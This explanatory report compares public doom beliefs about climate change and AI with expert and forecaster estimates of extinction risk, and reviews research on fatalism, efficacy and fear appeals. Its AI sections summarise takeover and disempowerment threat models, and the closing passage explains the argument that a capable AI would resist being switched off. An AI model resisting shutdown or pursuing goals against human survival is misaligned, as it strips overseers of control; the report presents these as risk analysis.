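# Fatalism about human extinction: how beliefs about climate change and AI compare with expert estimates, and what they do to people

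## What do extinction, doom belief and fatalism mean?

Fatalism about human extinction is the belief that humanity will die out, or survive, whatever people do. It can concern dangers such as climate change and artificial intelligence (AI), and prominent people have warned about both. António Guterres, the Secretary-General of the United Nations, called climate change an "existential threat". *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) quotes that phrase and criticises the vocabulary of climate catastrophe as unclear. In 2023 many leading technologists signed an open letter that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, according to *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025), a review of research on what could kill everyone.

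Some people are far more confident than most specialists that climate change or AI will cause human extinction. Whether they are right about the odds is a separate question from how the belief affects their wellbeing, their plans and their willingness to help. Psychologists have studied these effects much more for climate change than for AI.

The answers to both questions depend on what people mean when they say the end is coming. Matthew Billet, a social psychologist who studies such beliefs, said in DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that some people mean human extinction, and others mean the collapse or transformation of civilisation, or the physical destruction of the Earth.

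### Extinction, existential catastrophe, global catastrophe and collapse

Human extinction is the death of every human being. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins point out that a disaster would have to kill virtually everyone across all the environments people live in, and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or have children. In the AI route they describe, developers lose control of a system more capable than any human. Its goals give no weight to human survival, and in pursuing them it alters the Earth's environment until people cannot live in it. The climate route has more steps, and more people doubt it. In one model they review, very high concentrations of carbon dioxide break up a type of low cloud, which would add about 8 °C to the warming already under way. Even then, extinction would probably require another cause, such as war or disease among the survivors.

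Forecasters sometimes use a looser definition. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked specialists and superforecasters (people who have made unusually accurate short-range forecasts in tournaments) for the probability of various disasters. Its organisers counted any fall in the world's population below 5,000 as extinction, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*.

An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) divides such catastrophes into extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and an inescapable dystopia. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI catastrophe that need not begin with any killing. Firms and governments replace human workers and decision-makers with AI because it is cheaper and better. States that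 live off taxes on AI profits then have little reason to listen to their citizens, and people permanently lose the ability to steer the economy or the state. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues think extinction could follow, but their argument doesn't depend on it. A climate example would be a world so damaged by warming that the survivors of a nuclear war could never rebuild. Kemp and colleagues raise roughly this possibility when they warn that climate change could undermine recovery from another disaster.

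The wider term, existential catastrophe, is harder to define, because saying that humanity has lost its potential requires saying what that potential was. Kemp and colleagues call the usual definition "deeply ambiguous" for this reason. The wider term also makes estimates hard to compare. Every extinction is an existential catastrophe, so a person's probability for existential catastrophe should be at least as high as their probability for extinction, and it may be much higher. The informal term p(doom), meaning a person's probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe, doesn't separate the two. Two people who both give a p(doom) of 20% may have different outcomes and deadlines in mind.

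A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity without ending it. The tournament set the threshold at at least 10% of people dying within five years, which today would mean more than 800 million deaths. Kemp and colleagues use "global catastrophic risk" for a bigger and possibly slower disaster, in which 25% of the population dies and systems such as food supply are severely disrupted over years or decades. They call a 10% loss "decimation" and say it has precedents. Astral Codex Ten puts the toll of the Black Death and of Genghis Khan's conquests at about 20% of humanity each, but spread over decades, so it is unclear whether anything in recorded history would meet the tournament's five-year test. Climate change could cause a catastrophe on this scale if harvests failed in several major grain regions at once. With AI, the equivalent might be someone using AI tools to design a pathogen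 that kills a billion people before anyone contains it.

The collapse of civilisation is defined by what societies can still do, rather than by how many people die. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change*, an article on climate ethics, treats it as a steep decline in a society's capacity to provide essentials such as food, housing and security. Climate change might cause a collapse if heat, crop losses and conflict brought down governments across the hottest regions and the disorder spread through trade and migration. For AI, Kasirzadeh (2024) sets out an "accumulative hypothesis" in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, in which disinformation, cyberattacks, surveillance and lost jobs each do limited damage but together weaken institutions until a modest shock starts a chain of failures that ends in unrecoverable collapse. Many collapses would be milder. *Existential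 catastrophe*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, counts a collapse as existential only if it is global and irreversible.

### Four parts of a belief about the end

A doom belief is the belief that human extinction or the collapse of civilisation is likely or certain. Billet and his colleagues found they needed five dimensions to describe beliefs about the end of the world. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* lists these as how close the end is, whether humans will cause it, whether divine or supernatural forces will cause it, how much personal control one has over it, and whether it will be good or bad. The most useful parts for a comparison with expert estimates are probability, timing, cause and controllability. Probability isn't on Billet's list, but experts usually give their views as probabilities.

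The probability a person gives depends partly on elicitation, which is how the question is asked, including its wording, the response scale and any examples shown. The probability also means little without a date, because "humanity will go extinct" is close to certain over a long enough period but would be a startling claim about the next ten years.

Timing is also complicated because a disaster may become unavoidable long before people die from it. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, an essay about slow-moving disasters, quotes Ord as saying that his central concern about climate change is not that humanity would end this century. A person can therefore believe that this century will decide humanity's fate without expecting anyone now alive to see the end.

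Someone's view of what causes a threat is a poor guide to whether they think anything can be done about it. Humans cause climate change, yet a person may think that past emissions have already settled the outcome. People might also be able to deflect an asteroid, even though it has no human cause.

Four imaginary people show how probability and control can vary independently:

- Amina thinks there is a 70% chance that climate change will wipe out humanity by 2200 if governments carry on as they are. With fast cuts in emissions, she thinks, the chance would be 20%.
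- Ben also says 70%. He would say 70% if the world stopped emitting tomorrow, and 70% if it burned all the coal it could find.
- Clara gives AI a 2% chance of causing extinction by 2200, and thinks good safety rules would bring that down to 1%.
- Dev says 2% as well, with or without the rules. In his view advanced AI will turn out harmless or deadly for reasons that nobody can influence.

Ben and Dev are fatalists. Amina is not, although her forecast is just as grim as Ben's and thirty-five times worse than Dev's. Perceived control is the gap between two conditional probabilities: the chance of extinction if people make an effort and the chance if they don't. For Amina the gap is fifty percentage points and for Clara it is one. For a fatalist it is zero, wherever the starting figure lies. A survey that asked only for one probability would record the same answer from Amina and Ben. (Whether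 effort is worthwhile when the risk is very high is a separate question, about reasons, and the definitions don't settle it.)

Pessimism and worry both get confused with fatalism. Pessimism is the expectation of a bad outcome, so Amina is a pessimist, while Dev is a fatalist but not a pessimist. Gregersen, Doran and colleagues (2021), in *Outcome expectancies moderate the association between worry about climate change*, describe worry as repeated anxiousness or thoughts about something bad that might happen. Clara could worry every night about her 2%, while Ben might have made peace with his 70% years ago.

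Climate anxiety is distress about climate change, ranging from ordinary worry to symptoms that impair daily life. When severe, it can look like fatalism because the person may do nothing. Eco-paralysis, which means feeling too overwhelmed or powerless to act on environmental problems, is closer to fatalism, but a person with it may believe that action would work and still be unable to start. Denial differs from fatalism because a denier says there is no serious danger, whereas Ben thinks the danger is enormous, even though neither has cut their emissions.

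### Efficacy, and what fear does with and without it

Psychologists divide the sense of control into more specific beliefs. Self-efficacy is the belief that one can carry out an action. Response efficacy, or outcome expectancy, is the belief that the action will reduce the danger. The distinction between these two follows Albert Bandura's work. Collective efficacy is the belief that a group can achieve its aim by acting together.

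The questions that Gregersen and colleagues took from the European Social Survey, a long-running study of public attitudes, illustrate the differences. Respondents said how confident they were that they could use less energy than they do now (self-efficacy), and how likely it was that limiting their own energy use would help reduce climate change (response efficacy). They also said how likely it was that climate change would be reduced if large numbers of people limited their energy use, which is closest to collective efficacy as defined above. The researchers instead use the term "collective efficacy" for a fourth question, about whether large numbers of people would actually do so.

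That fourth question identifies a position that is easily confused with fatalism. Suppose someone thinks that an international treaty on AI would work but that governments will never sign one. On the strict definition, this person is not a fatalist, because they think the outcome depends on what people do, even though they expect people to do the wrong thing. They may feel as helpless as Ben, but a good argument that governments can be brought to sign might change their mind, while it would not change his.

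Efficacy is central to research on fear appeals, which are messages that describe a serious danger to get people to follow a recommendation. The best-known theory is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992. Witte (1995), *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, describes two appraisals. People first judge how severe the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If they judge the threat to be low, they do nothing, however easy the remedy. Her example is radon, a gas that seeps into houses and can cause lung cancer. Testing for it was simple and cheap, but few people responded because most didn't think it threatened them.

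If the threat seems serious, people then judge whether they can do anything about it. Those who think they can will try to control the danger. For example, a person who fears skin cancer and trusts sunscreen buys sunscreen. Those who think they can't will try to control their fear by avoiding the subject, playing down the threat or dismissing the message as manipulation. In Witte's account, perceived threat determines how strongly people react, and perceived efficacy, their belief that they can avert the threat, determines which of these responses they choose. She also proposes a critical point. Someone with moderate perceived efficacy becomes more willing to act as the threat grows, until the threat outweighs their confidence that they can avert it. They then stop trying to control the danger and start managing their fear. The standard prediction is that people facing a serious threat will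 act when their perceived efficacy is high and avoid the subject when it is low. If this prediction is right, some denial may begin as a sense of helplessness.

The prediction has a strong version, that frightening people without offering them a remedy makes matters worse, and a weak version, that it just works less well. Practical guides often give the strong version. ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*, for instance, warns that health messages can backfire if they don't explain how to reduce a risk. Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015) tested both versions in *Appealing to Fear*, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) of 248 samples and more than 27,000 people. On average, fear appeals had a modest positive effect (0.29 standard deviations on a combined measure of attitudes, intentions and behaviour). They worked better with statements about efficacy,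 which supports the weak version, but the researchers found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

This is good evidence about the effects of messages but weaker evidence about what people feel and believe. Only 71 of the 248 studies measured fear directly, and leaving a reassuring sentence out of a leaflet is very different from convincing somebody that nothing can be done. The remedies also differ. Sunscreen protects the person who wears it, but nobody can buy private protection from extinction, so people who think their own actions achieve little may be right. It therefore seems unsafe to assume that the results apply unchanged to beliefs about extinction.

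How much a claim can tell us therefore depends largely on the kind of study behind it. A one-time survey can show that two things go together, for example that people who feel powerless also do less about climate change. It can't show which causes the other, or whether a third factor, such as depression or political outlook, causes both. Researchers can adjust only for the third factors they measured. A study over time, which asks the same people the same questions again months or years later, can show whether the sense of powerlessness came before the inactivity. That rules out some explanations, but something else may still have caused both. Both designs provide correlational evidence. In a randomised experiment, researchers assign people by chance to read, say, a hopeless article or a neutral one. The groups then differ at the outset only by luck, so a later difference larger than luck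 would explain is an effect of the article. Experiments provide the strongest evidence of the three on cause and effect, but they usually test a small exposure over a short time. No researcher can randomly assign people to spend ten years believing that humanity is finished, so evidence on how a settled doom belief affects a person's life has to come mostly from surveys and studies over time.

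## How likely do experts think human extinction from climate change is?

Few people have estimated the chance that climate change will cause human extinction. Most of their estimates are 1% or less for this century, and far lower for climate change acting alone. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament has no estimate because its organisers left climate change out, after experts advised them that its effects would come too slowly to kill a tenth of humanity within five years.

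### The numerical estimates

The most detailed forecasts appear in Good Judgment's *Superforecasting Long-Term Risks and Climate Change* (2022). Some of the company's about 180 superforecasters estimated the chance that climate change will be a cause of human extinction. Their combined forecast was 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2300.

The typical forecaster's estimates were lower than these figures. For 2100, almost everyone answered between 0% and 1%, and the median within that group was 0.00055%, or about 1 in 180,000. One person said 10%. For 2300, 21 of the 26 forecasters answered between 0% and 1%, with a median of 0.05% (1 in 2,000). Four more gave between 2% and 5%, and one gave 55%. Good Judgment has its own methods for combining forecasts, but a simple average would also come to about 3%, with the 55% answer contributing roughly two of those three percentage points.

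In *The precipice*, Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change in the next hundred years at about 1 in 1,000. The estimate covers extinction and also a permanent collapse that leaves survivors. It includes catastrophes that become unavoidable within the century, even if the worst effects arrive later. Ord warned that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low.

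*Climate change*, a career-advice profile from 80,000 Hours, rates climate change as hundreds of times less likely to cause extinction directly than threats such as catastrophic pandemics. Its author, Benjamin Hilton, has defended an estimate of 1 in 10,000. The profile guessed that the indirect risk, from climate change making other threats worse, was at most about ten times higher than the direct risk.

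These estimates are less trustworthy than their precision suggests. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions about the near future, where their answers could be checked. Nobody has a track record of forecasting human extinction, or much practice at telling a 1 in 2,000 chance from a 1 in 200,000 chance. The estimates also come from a small group of connected people and organisations. The Forethought Foundation commissioned the superforecasts to accompany a book by the philosopher William MacAskill, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, which Ord has advised. None of the figures comes from a survey of climate scientists, although ten subject specialists commented on the superforecasters' first answers.

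### Why a "necessary cause" and a "direct cause" give different numbers

The superforecasters' question defined "cause" broadly. In a version for the public, Good Judgment Open's *Will climate change be a cause of human extinction by 2100?* (2022), climate change counts as a cause if it would be enough to cause extinction on its own, or if it is a necessary part of a combination of events that causes extinction.

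If drought caused by climate change pushed two countries into a war, and one of them released an engineered virus that killed everyone, the virus would be the direct cause of extinction. Climate change would still be a necessary cause if the war would not have happened without the drought. This scenario therefore counts towards the superforecasters' 1%, but not towards an estimate of the direct risk. Extinction from heat alone would count towards both. The probability that climate change is a necessary cause therefore can't be lower than the probability that it is the direct cause, and it may be much higher.

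One superforecaster added up the indirect risk by guessing the chance of extinction by 2100 from each of several threats, and then the share of those extinctions that would not happen without climate change. Multiplying the two gives climate change's contribution.

| Threat | Chance of extinction by 2100 | Share that requires climate change | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 10% | 0.01% |
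| Engineered pandemics | 0.1% | 10% | 0.01% |
| AI | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nanotechnology | 0.1% | 10% | 0.01% |
| Volcanoes, asteroids and other natural risks | 0.01% | 30% | 0.003% |
| Unknown threats | 0.1% | 5% | 0.005% |
| Total | | | 0.048% |

The total is about 1 in 2,000, but it is sensitive to the inputs, which are guesses. If the forecaster had put the risk from AI at 10%, for example, the total would have nearly tripled. A person's estimate for climate change can therefore depend heavily on what they think about technologies such as AI. Estimates for different threats also can't simply be added together, because the war in the example above would be counted under both climate change and pandemics.

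### How much warming to expect

The risk depends on how hot the planet gets. The latest projections come from the UN Environment Programme's (UNEP) annual emissions report, published on 21 October 2026. Under current policies, warming could reach 2.8°C above pre-industrial levels by 2100 and would continue after that, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). If countries carried out their climate pledges in full and then made similar efforts, the figure would be 2.6°C. If they also met their net-zero targets, it would be about 2.1°C. The world has already warmed by roughly 1.4°C, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026).

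The figure for current policies is the same as in UNEP's previous edition, *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025). The year before that, it was 3.1°C. The outlook under the pledges has worsened from 2.3–2.5°C in 2025, which NDTV attributes to the United States' withdrawal from the Paris Agreement and to upward revisions of past emissions.

It is quite possible that this century will be hotter than these figures suggest, since UNEP gives its projection for the pledges a 66% probability, according to the Polish news site OKO.press' *ONZ* (2026). For extinction, the hottest outcomes matter most. *Climate Change & Longtermism* (2023), a book-length report published alongside MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, put the most likely warming under current policies at around 2.7°C, with about a 5% chance of 4°C and well below a 1% chance of 6°C. It estimated that burning all the fossil fuels would most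 likely cause 7°C of warming, with a 1 in 6 chance of more than 9.5°C.

The hottest outcomes look less likely than they did when Ord wrote his book. He gives two reasons in *The Precipice Revisited*. First, emissions are well below those in RCP 8.5, the worst of the standard scenarios and the basis of many of the direst predictions. Second, scientists have a better estimate of climate sensitivity, roughly the warming that would follow if the concentration of carbon dioxide doubled. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, used to say it was likely between 1.5°C and 4.5°C. That left about a 1 in 6 chance of a value above 4.5°C, and much of the existential risk came from those high values. The IPCC now gives a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C and a 95% chance that the value is below 5°C.

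Ord points out that people reduced the risk by emitting less than they otherwise would have, whereas the narrower range for climate sensitivity only showed that the risk was already smaller than scientists had feared. The lower emissions are evidence against fatalism because people's actions changed the odds.

### The routes from warming to extinction

Lethal heat is the simplest way climate change could cause human extinction. Scientists measure this danger with the wet-bulb temperature, which combines heat and humidity. Above about 35°C, sweating can't cool the body, and even a healthy person resting in the shade will die within hours. Older people and outdoor workers die at lower temperatures. Climate change could make parts of the tropics this dangerous for some of the year. To cause extinction, however, the heat would have to reach every inhabited region, and people would have to be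 unable to escape it through migration or air conditioning. One of Good Judgment's forecasters wrote that in climate models, large areas become deadly to mammals and birds only with more than 6°C of warming. With 3°C, most land would not stay above the limit for long. Heat could kill a great many people, but it seems one of the least plausible causes of extinction.

Crop failure could do serious damage at lower temperatures. Kemp and colleagues cite research on the four countries that export the most maize. The chance that all four lose more than a tenth of their harvest in the same year is 7% with 2°C of warming and 86% with 4°C. Such losses could lead to export bans and famine in countries that import their food. However, the world's cereal yields have nearly tripled in sixty years, and the superforecasters expected them to keep rising despite the warming. A loss of 10%, or even 50%, would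 also be far from enough to cause extinction. Food would have to run out everywhere and stay scarce for years, even for small groups living by fishing or on newly warm land in the north. Famine is also limited as a cause of extinction because a smaller population needs less food.

Tipping points make estimates of extinction risk less certain. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a change, such as the loss of an ice sheet, keeps going by itself. In a tipping cascade, one such change sets off others. UNEP warns that every fraction of a degree raises the risk of irreversible damage to ice sheets, frozen ground, ocean circulation and coral reefs. The superforecasters' median forecast was that nearly 30% of the Amazon would turn into savannah or grassland by 2100.

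For a cascade to cause extinction, it would have to destroy most of the ecosystems people depend on, faster than people could adapt. One of the more worried superforecasters argued that warming of 5°C by about 2100 would start a mass extinction comparable to the five largest in Earth's history, and that few animals larger than a rabbit survived those. The forecaster thought human extinction would probably take many centuries in this scenario, but doubted that anyone could rule out its happening within two centuries.

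But humans, unlike other large animals, can farm, store food and build shelters. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a 2018 literature survey that found growing scepticism that species loss threatens human survival. According to the survey, civilisation would survive unless something extreme happened, such as the loss of 90% of biodiversity. Still, nobody has observed a modern society living through a mass extinction, so this risk is more uncertain than the risk from heat.

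A runaway greenhouse effect, in the strict sense, is warming that feeds on itself until the oceans boil away, as may have happened on Venus. It would leave no survivors. Some of the superforecasters worried that methane from thawing permafrost and from frozen deposits under the sea could start this process, though one of them also called the science of these feedbacks "very murky". But about 55 million years ago, a huge release of carbon made the planet much hotter than it is now, and the oceans did not boil away. Most climate scientists doubt that burning fossil fuels could set off a true runaway.

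Large feedbacks that fall short of a runaway are harder to rule out. For example, the break-up of low clouds could add 8°C. In the model that ÓhÉigeartaigh describes, this happens at a carbon dioxide concentration of about 1,300 parts per million, roughly three times today's level. Current policies would not bring the world near that concentration this century. The scientists who built the model say that it remains very uncertain.

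War and societal collapse probably account for most of the risk of extinction from climate change. Conflict was a prominent concern among Good Judgment's forecasters. Climate change could make food and water scarce, which could lead to fighting that might involve nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or AI. Some forecasters imagined a faction that was losing a war deciding to kill the rest of humanity along with itself. Climate change could also leave civilisation less able to survive a different disaster. For example, a volcanic eruption that a healthy civilisation would survive might destroy one that had already lost its harvests and institutions.

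Hilton's main objection is that such stories need many rare things to happen, and each extra step makes the whole story less likely. He admits that there may be many such stories, and their probabilities add up. He also thinks that a catastrophe could be large and still fall far short of an existential one. For example, ÓhÉigeartaigh reports one team's estimate that a nuclear war between Russia and the United States could kill more than 5 billion people, mostly because smoke would block sunlight and crops would fail. Another team expects much less smoke. Even on the higher estimate, billions of people would survive, and ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks that a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly.

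*The most important climate change uncertainty*, an essay on the EA Forum, criticises the use of economic models to argue that the risk of collapse is low. The models leave out war and mass migration because these are so hard to model, so they can't show that either is unlikely. The essay adds that this doesn't mean the risk of collapse is very high. The omission is a reason to treat any estimate as uncertain, including a low one.

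### Are the worst cases under-studied?

In "Climate Endgame", Kemp and colleagues argue that this ignorance is dangerous and that scientists have neglected the worst outcomes of climate change, including human extinction. They blame this neglect partly on the international targets of 1.5°C and 2°C, which drew research towards low levels of warming, and partly on a scientific culture of avoiding dramatic claims.

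Kemp and colleagues give several reasons to take the worst cases seriously. Changes in climate played a part in all five of the great mass extinctions and in the fall of some past societies. Climate change could also set off other disasters, such as wars and epidemics, or weaken many systems at once so that they fail together. They therefore want a research programme on how warming could cause mass deaths and how damage spreads from one system to another. They don't estimate the probability of extinction, and people who cite their paper as a prediction of extinction are misreading it.

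Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022) replied in a letter, *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, that extreme scenarios already feature heavily in climate research because so many studies assume implausibly high emissions. Ord's points about emissions and climate sensitivity partly support this, since both make extreme warming less likely than it seemed a decade ago. But Kemp and colleagues had also argued that even modest warming might lead to catastrophe if societies turn out to be fragile, and lower temperature forecasts don't rule that out.

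Both sides may be right about different things. A study of maize yields under very high emissions examines an extreme scenario, but we can learn little from it about whether governments would survive the resulting food shortage. There seems to be plenty of research on the physical effects of high temperatures, but less on how societies break down under them.

The IPCC has published no probability of human extinction. The extinction figures in its latest full assessment, completed in 2023, concern other species. With 1.5°C of warming, for instance, 3% to 14% of the land species it assessed would probably face a very high risk of extinction. The IPCC also warns that time is running out to secure a "liveable and sustainable future for all". This warning is about how people will live, but it is easily mistaken for a prediction of human extinction. An estimate of extinction risk would have to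 start from the overall probability of reaching warming levels such as 4°C or 6°C, which the IPCC doesn't give because it doesn't say how likely each emissions scenario is. The lack of an extinction estimate doesn't mean that the IPCC considers the risk to be zero, but nobody can cite the IPCC for the claim that humanity is likely to die out.

### A low risk of extinction and a great deal of harm

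A forecast of "no extinction" can be correct even if nearly everyone dies. One superforecaster, explaining why extinction was so unlikely, imagined 50,000 to 100,000 people surviving "even in the most dire circumstances", which is less than 0.01% of today's population.

Most of the superforecasters thought catastrophic effects were quite possible, with some chance of billions of deaths. They expected people in poor countries to suffer most. Several thought climate change could bring down civilisation, which Good Judgment gives as the forecasters' main reason for paying attention to unlikely, extreme outcomes. One forecaster who thought extinction very unlikely still called climate change one of the greatest challenges of the next eighty years, perhaps the greatest.

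Some of the harm has already begun. When UNEP published its report, António Guterres spoke of deadly floods, brutal heatwaves and wildfires, and said that those least responsible were suffering "first and worst". The report concludes that the world can no longer avoid passing 1.5°C, at least for a time, but it also describes a path on which warming peaks at about 1.7°C to 1.8°C around the middle of the century and has an even chance of returning to 1.5°C or below by 2100. Someone who heard only the first finding could easily think it is too late to act. The path back to 1.5°C would require very fast cuts in emissions and removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, which may prove impossible. Smaller efforts would still lower the peak, because five years of carbon dioxide emissions at the current rate add about 0.1°C to it, according to Mail & Guardian.

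## How likely do experts think human extinction from AI is?

AI researchers who answer surveys typically put the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a comparable loss of human control, at 5% or 10%. Superforecasters usually give much lower figures. Individual specialists' estimates span almost the whole scale. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, and the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero.

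### The largest survey of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has surveyed researchers since 2016. It collected answers for its fourth survey in December 2024 but published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. About 10% replied, leaving 1,580 respondents after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

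The best-known question is how likely future advances in AI are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes this wording from the 2023 survey, in which the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. In the 2024 survey, the median was 10% and the mean was 18.3%.

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania quotes figures that appear to come from the 2024 survey. A quarter of the researchers answered 1% or less, a quarter answered 25% or more, and some answered 100%.

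The doubling of the median in a year probably exaggerates how much opinion changed. The mean rose by only about two percentage points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from one to the next. Across the three versions of the question that AI Impacts used, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. If two or three people in every hundred had said 5% instead, the median would have fallen below 10%.

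AI Impacts assigned the three versions at random to check whether the wording mattered. One of them asked about the next hundred years, while the main version has no deadline. In 2023 all three had medians of 5% or 10%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, so the result doesn't depend on a single phrase. The similarity is slightly odd, though, because the chance of a catastrophe within a hundred years can't be higher than the chance of one ever happening, and would normally be lower. Perhaps researchers think an AI catastrophe will come this century or not at all, or perhaps many of them give the deadline little thought.

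The survey's answers about timing give some support to the second explanation. Researchers thought there was an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. For the automation of every occupation, the even-chance date was 2098. The dates are 56 years apart even though the two achievements sound nearly the same, and Portfolio reports that the survey team doesn't know why the gap is so large. If wording can shift a date by half a century, the same researchers' estimates of the probability of extinction should be treated with some caution.

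Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the 2023 survey after a wave of headlines about a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Those headlines left out that the question also covered futures in which people survive but permanently lose control. A researcher who answers 10% may mostly have that outcome in mind. At least one AI safety researcher has guessed that if AI systems took over, extinction would follow about one time in four. Someone with that view who put the chance of a takeover at 10% would put the chance of extinction at 2.5%. The survey doesn't show how the typical researcher would split the figure between the two outcomes.

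AI researchers who think extinction has a 10% chance may still worry more about deepfakes, since deepfakes are already here. In the 2024 survey, 83% thought that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Portfolio also mentions a separate study that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, and only 3% named existential risk.

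The survey was published more than eighteen months after it was conducted. AI changed a good deal in that time, and researchers' opinions may have changed too. In December 2024, 34% of researchers preferred faster development of AI over the next five years, and the same share preferred slower. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. The samples and questions may differ too much for an exact comparison.

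### Forecasts of mass death

Forecasters usually answer a narrower question, about how many people would die. The Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the ninth round, in which it asked how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. Such an event meets this report's definition of a global catastrophe, which includes extinction but also many disasters that billions of people would survive.

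The panel answered in late spring 2026. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, gives the medians:

| Deadline | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 2050 | 2% | 0.88% |
| 2100 | 5% | 2.4% |

Anyone who thinks there is a 5% chance that a tenth of humanity will die should put the chance of extinction at 5% or less, because extinction would include those deaths. The panel's result is compatible with the higher median of 10% among researchers in the AI Impacts survey, because that survey's main question has no deadline and also covers permanent disempowerment, which need not involve any deaths.

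When the institute also asked the forecasters to assume rapid AI progress, both groups roughly doubled their estimates. Optimists and pessimists agreed that slower progress would considerably reduce the risk, because society would have time to adapt. So these forecasters don't regard the outcome as fixed, and their figures already include a guess about how fast companies and governments will let AI develop.

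### The 2022 tournament

The most widely quoted forecasts of literal human extinction from AI come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, it ran from June to October 2022 and brought together superforecasters and specialists in the various risks. It ended a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its forecasts are best read as what participants thought before most of the world was paying attention to AI.

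The organisers wanted to find out whether argument would bring the forecasts of AI specialists and superforecasters closer together. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams, where they explained their reasoning and tried to change one another's minds, with prizes for doing this well. Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. By the end, the median AI specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

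The participants also forecast the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The specialists' median was 12% and the superforecasters' was 2.13%. Both groups therefore seem to have thought that most AI catastrophes this deadly would leave survivors.

The 2026 panel answered a very similar question. The superforecasters' median was 2.4%, close to the tournament's 2.13% even after four years of rapid progress in AI, while the experts' median fell from 12% to 5%. The two groups of experts contain different people, so the drop doesn't show that experts have become less worried. The tournament recruited people who study existential risks, and about half of the experts who signed up dropped out, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed for months may have been unusually committed to the subject.

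Both groups in the tournament underestimated how quickly AI would improve. The typical superforecaster expected an AI system to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians, in 2035, and the typical expert expected it in 2030. It happened in July 2025. The superforecasters' larger error is some reason to give less weight to their low estimates of risk. It is a weak reason on its own, because a person can be wrong about when machines will solve hard mathematics problems and still be right that such machines won't kill everyone.

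*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later, smaller study by the Forecasting Research Institute, which brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The worried participants, all of them specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, most of them superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The two groups worked together to find events before 2030 that would change their minds, but neither side changed its estimate much. They disagreed much less about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would do humanity severe harm over the next thousand years, such as a major fall in population or very low wellbeing. Much of their dispute was therefore about how soon powerful AI would arrive and how much time people would have to adjust.

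### Why the experts disagree

Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire by counting past fires, but extinction caused by AI has no base rate because no species on Earth has ever built something more intelligent than itself. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable. He also said "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Without past cases to count, people's estimates depend on what they compare advanced AI to. They will start from a high number if they compare it to a new species that outcompetes an older one, and a low number if they compare it to earlier technologies that people feared too much.

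Much then depends on whether people could control such a system. Severin Field surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning and found two clusters of belief. People in the first see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think future systems will have no goals of their own and we can switch off any that misbehave. People in the second see AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself.

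The argument for the second view rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that a system is more likely to achieve its goal, whatever that goal is, if it keeps running and has more resources. A sufficiently capable system would therefore have a reason to resist being switched off, even if nobody had designed it to value its own survival. A sceptic can accept this reasoning and still reply that people own the computers and can unplug them.

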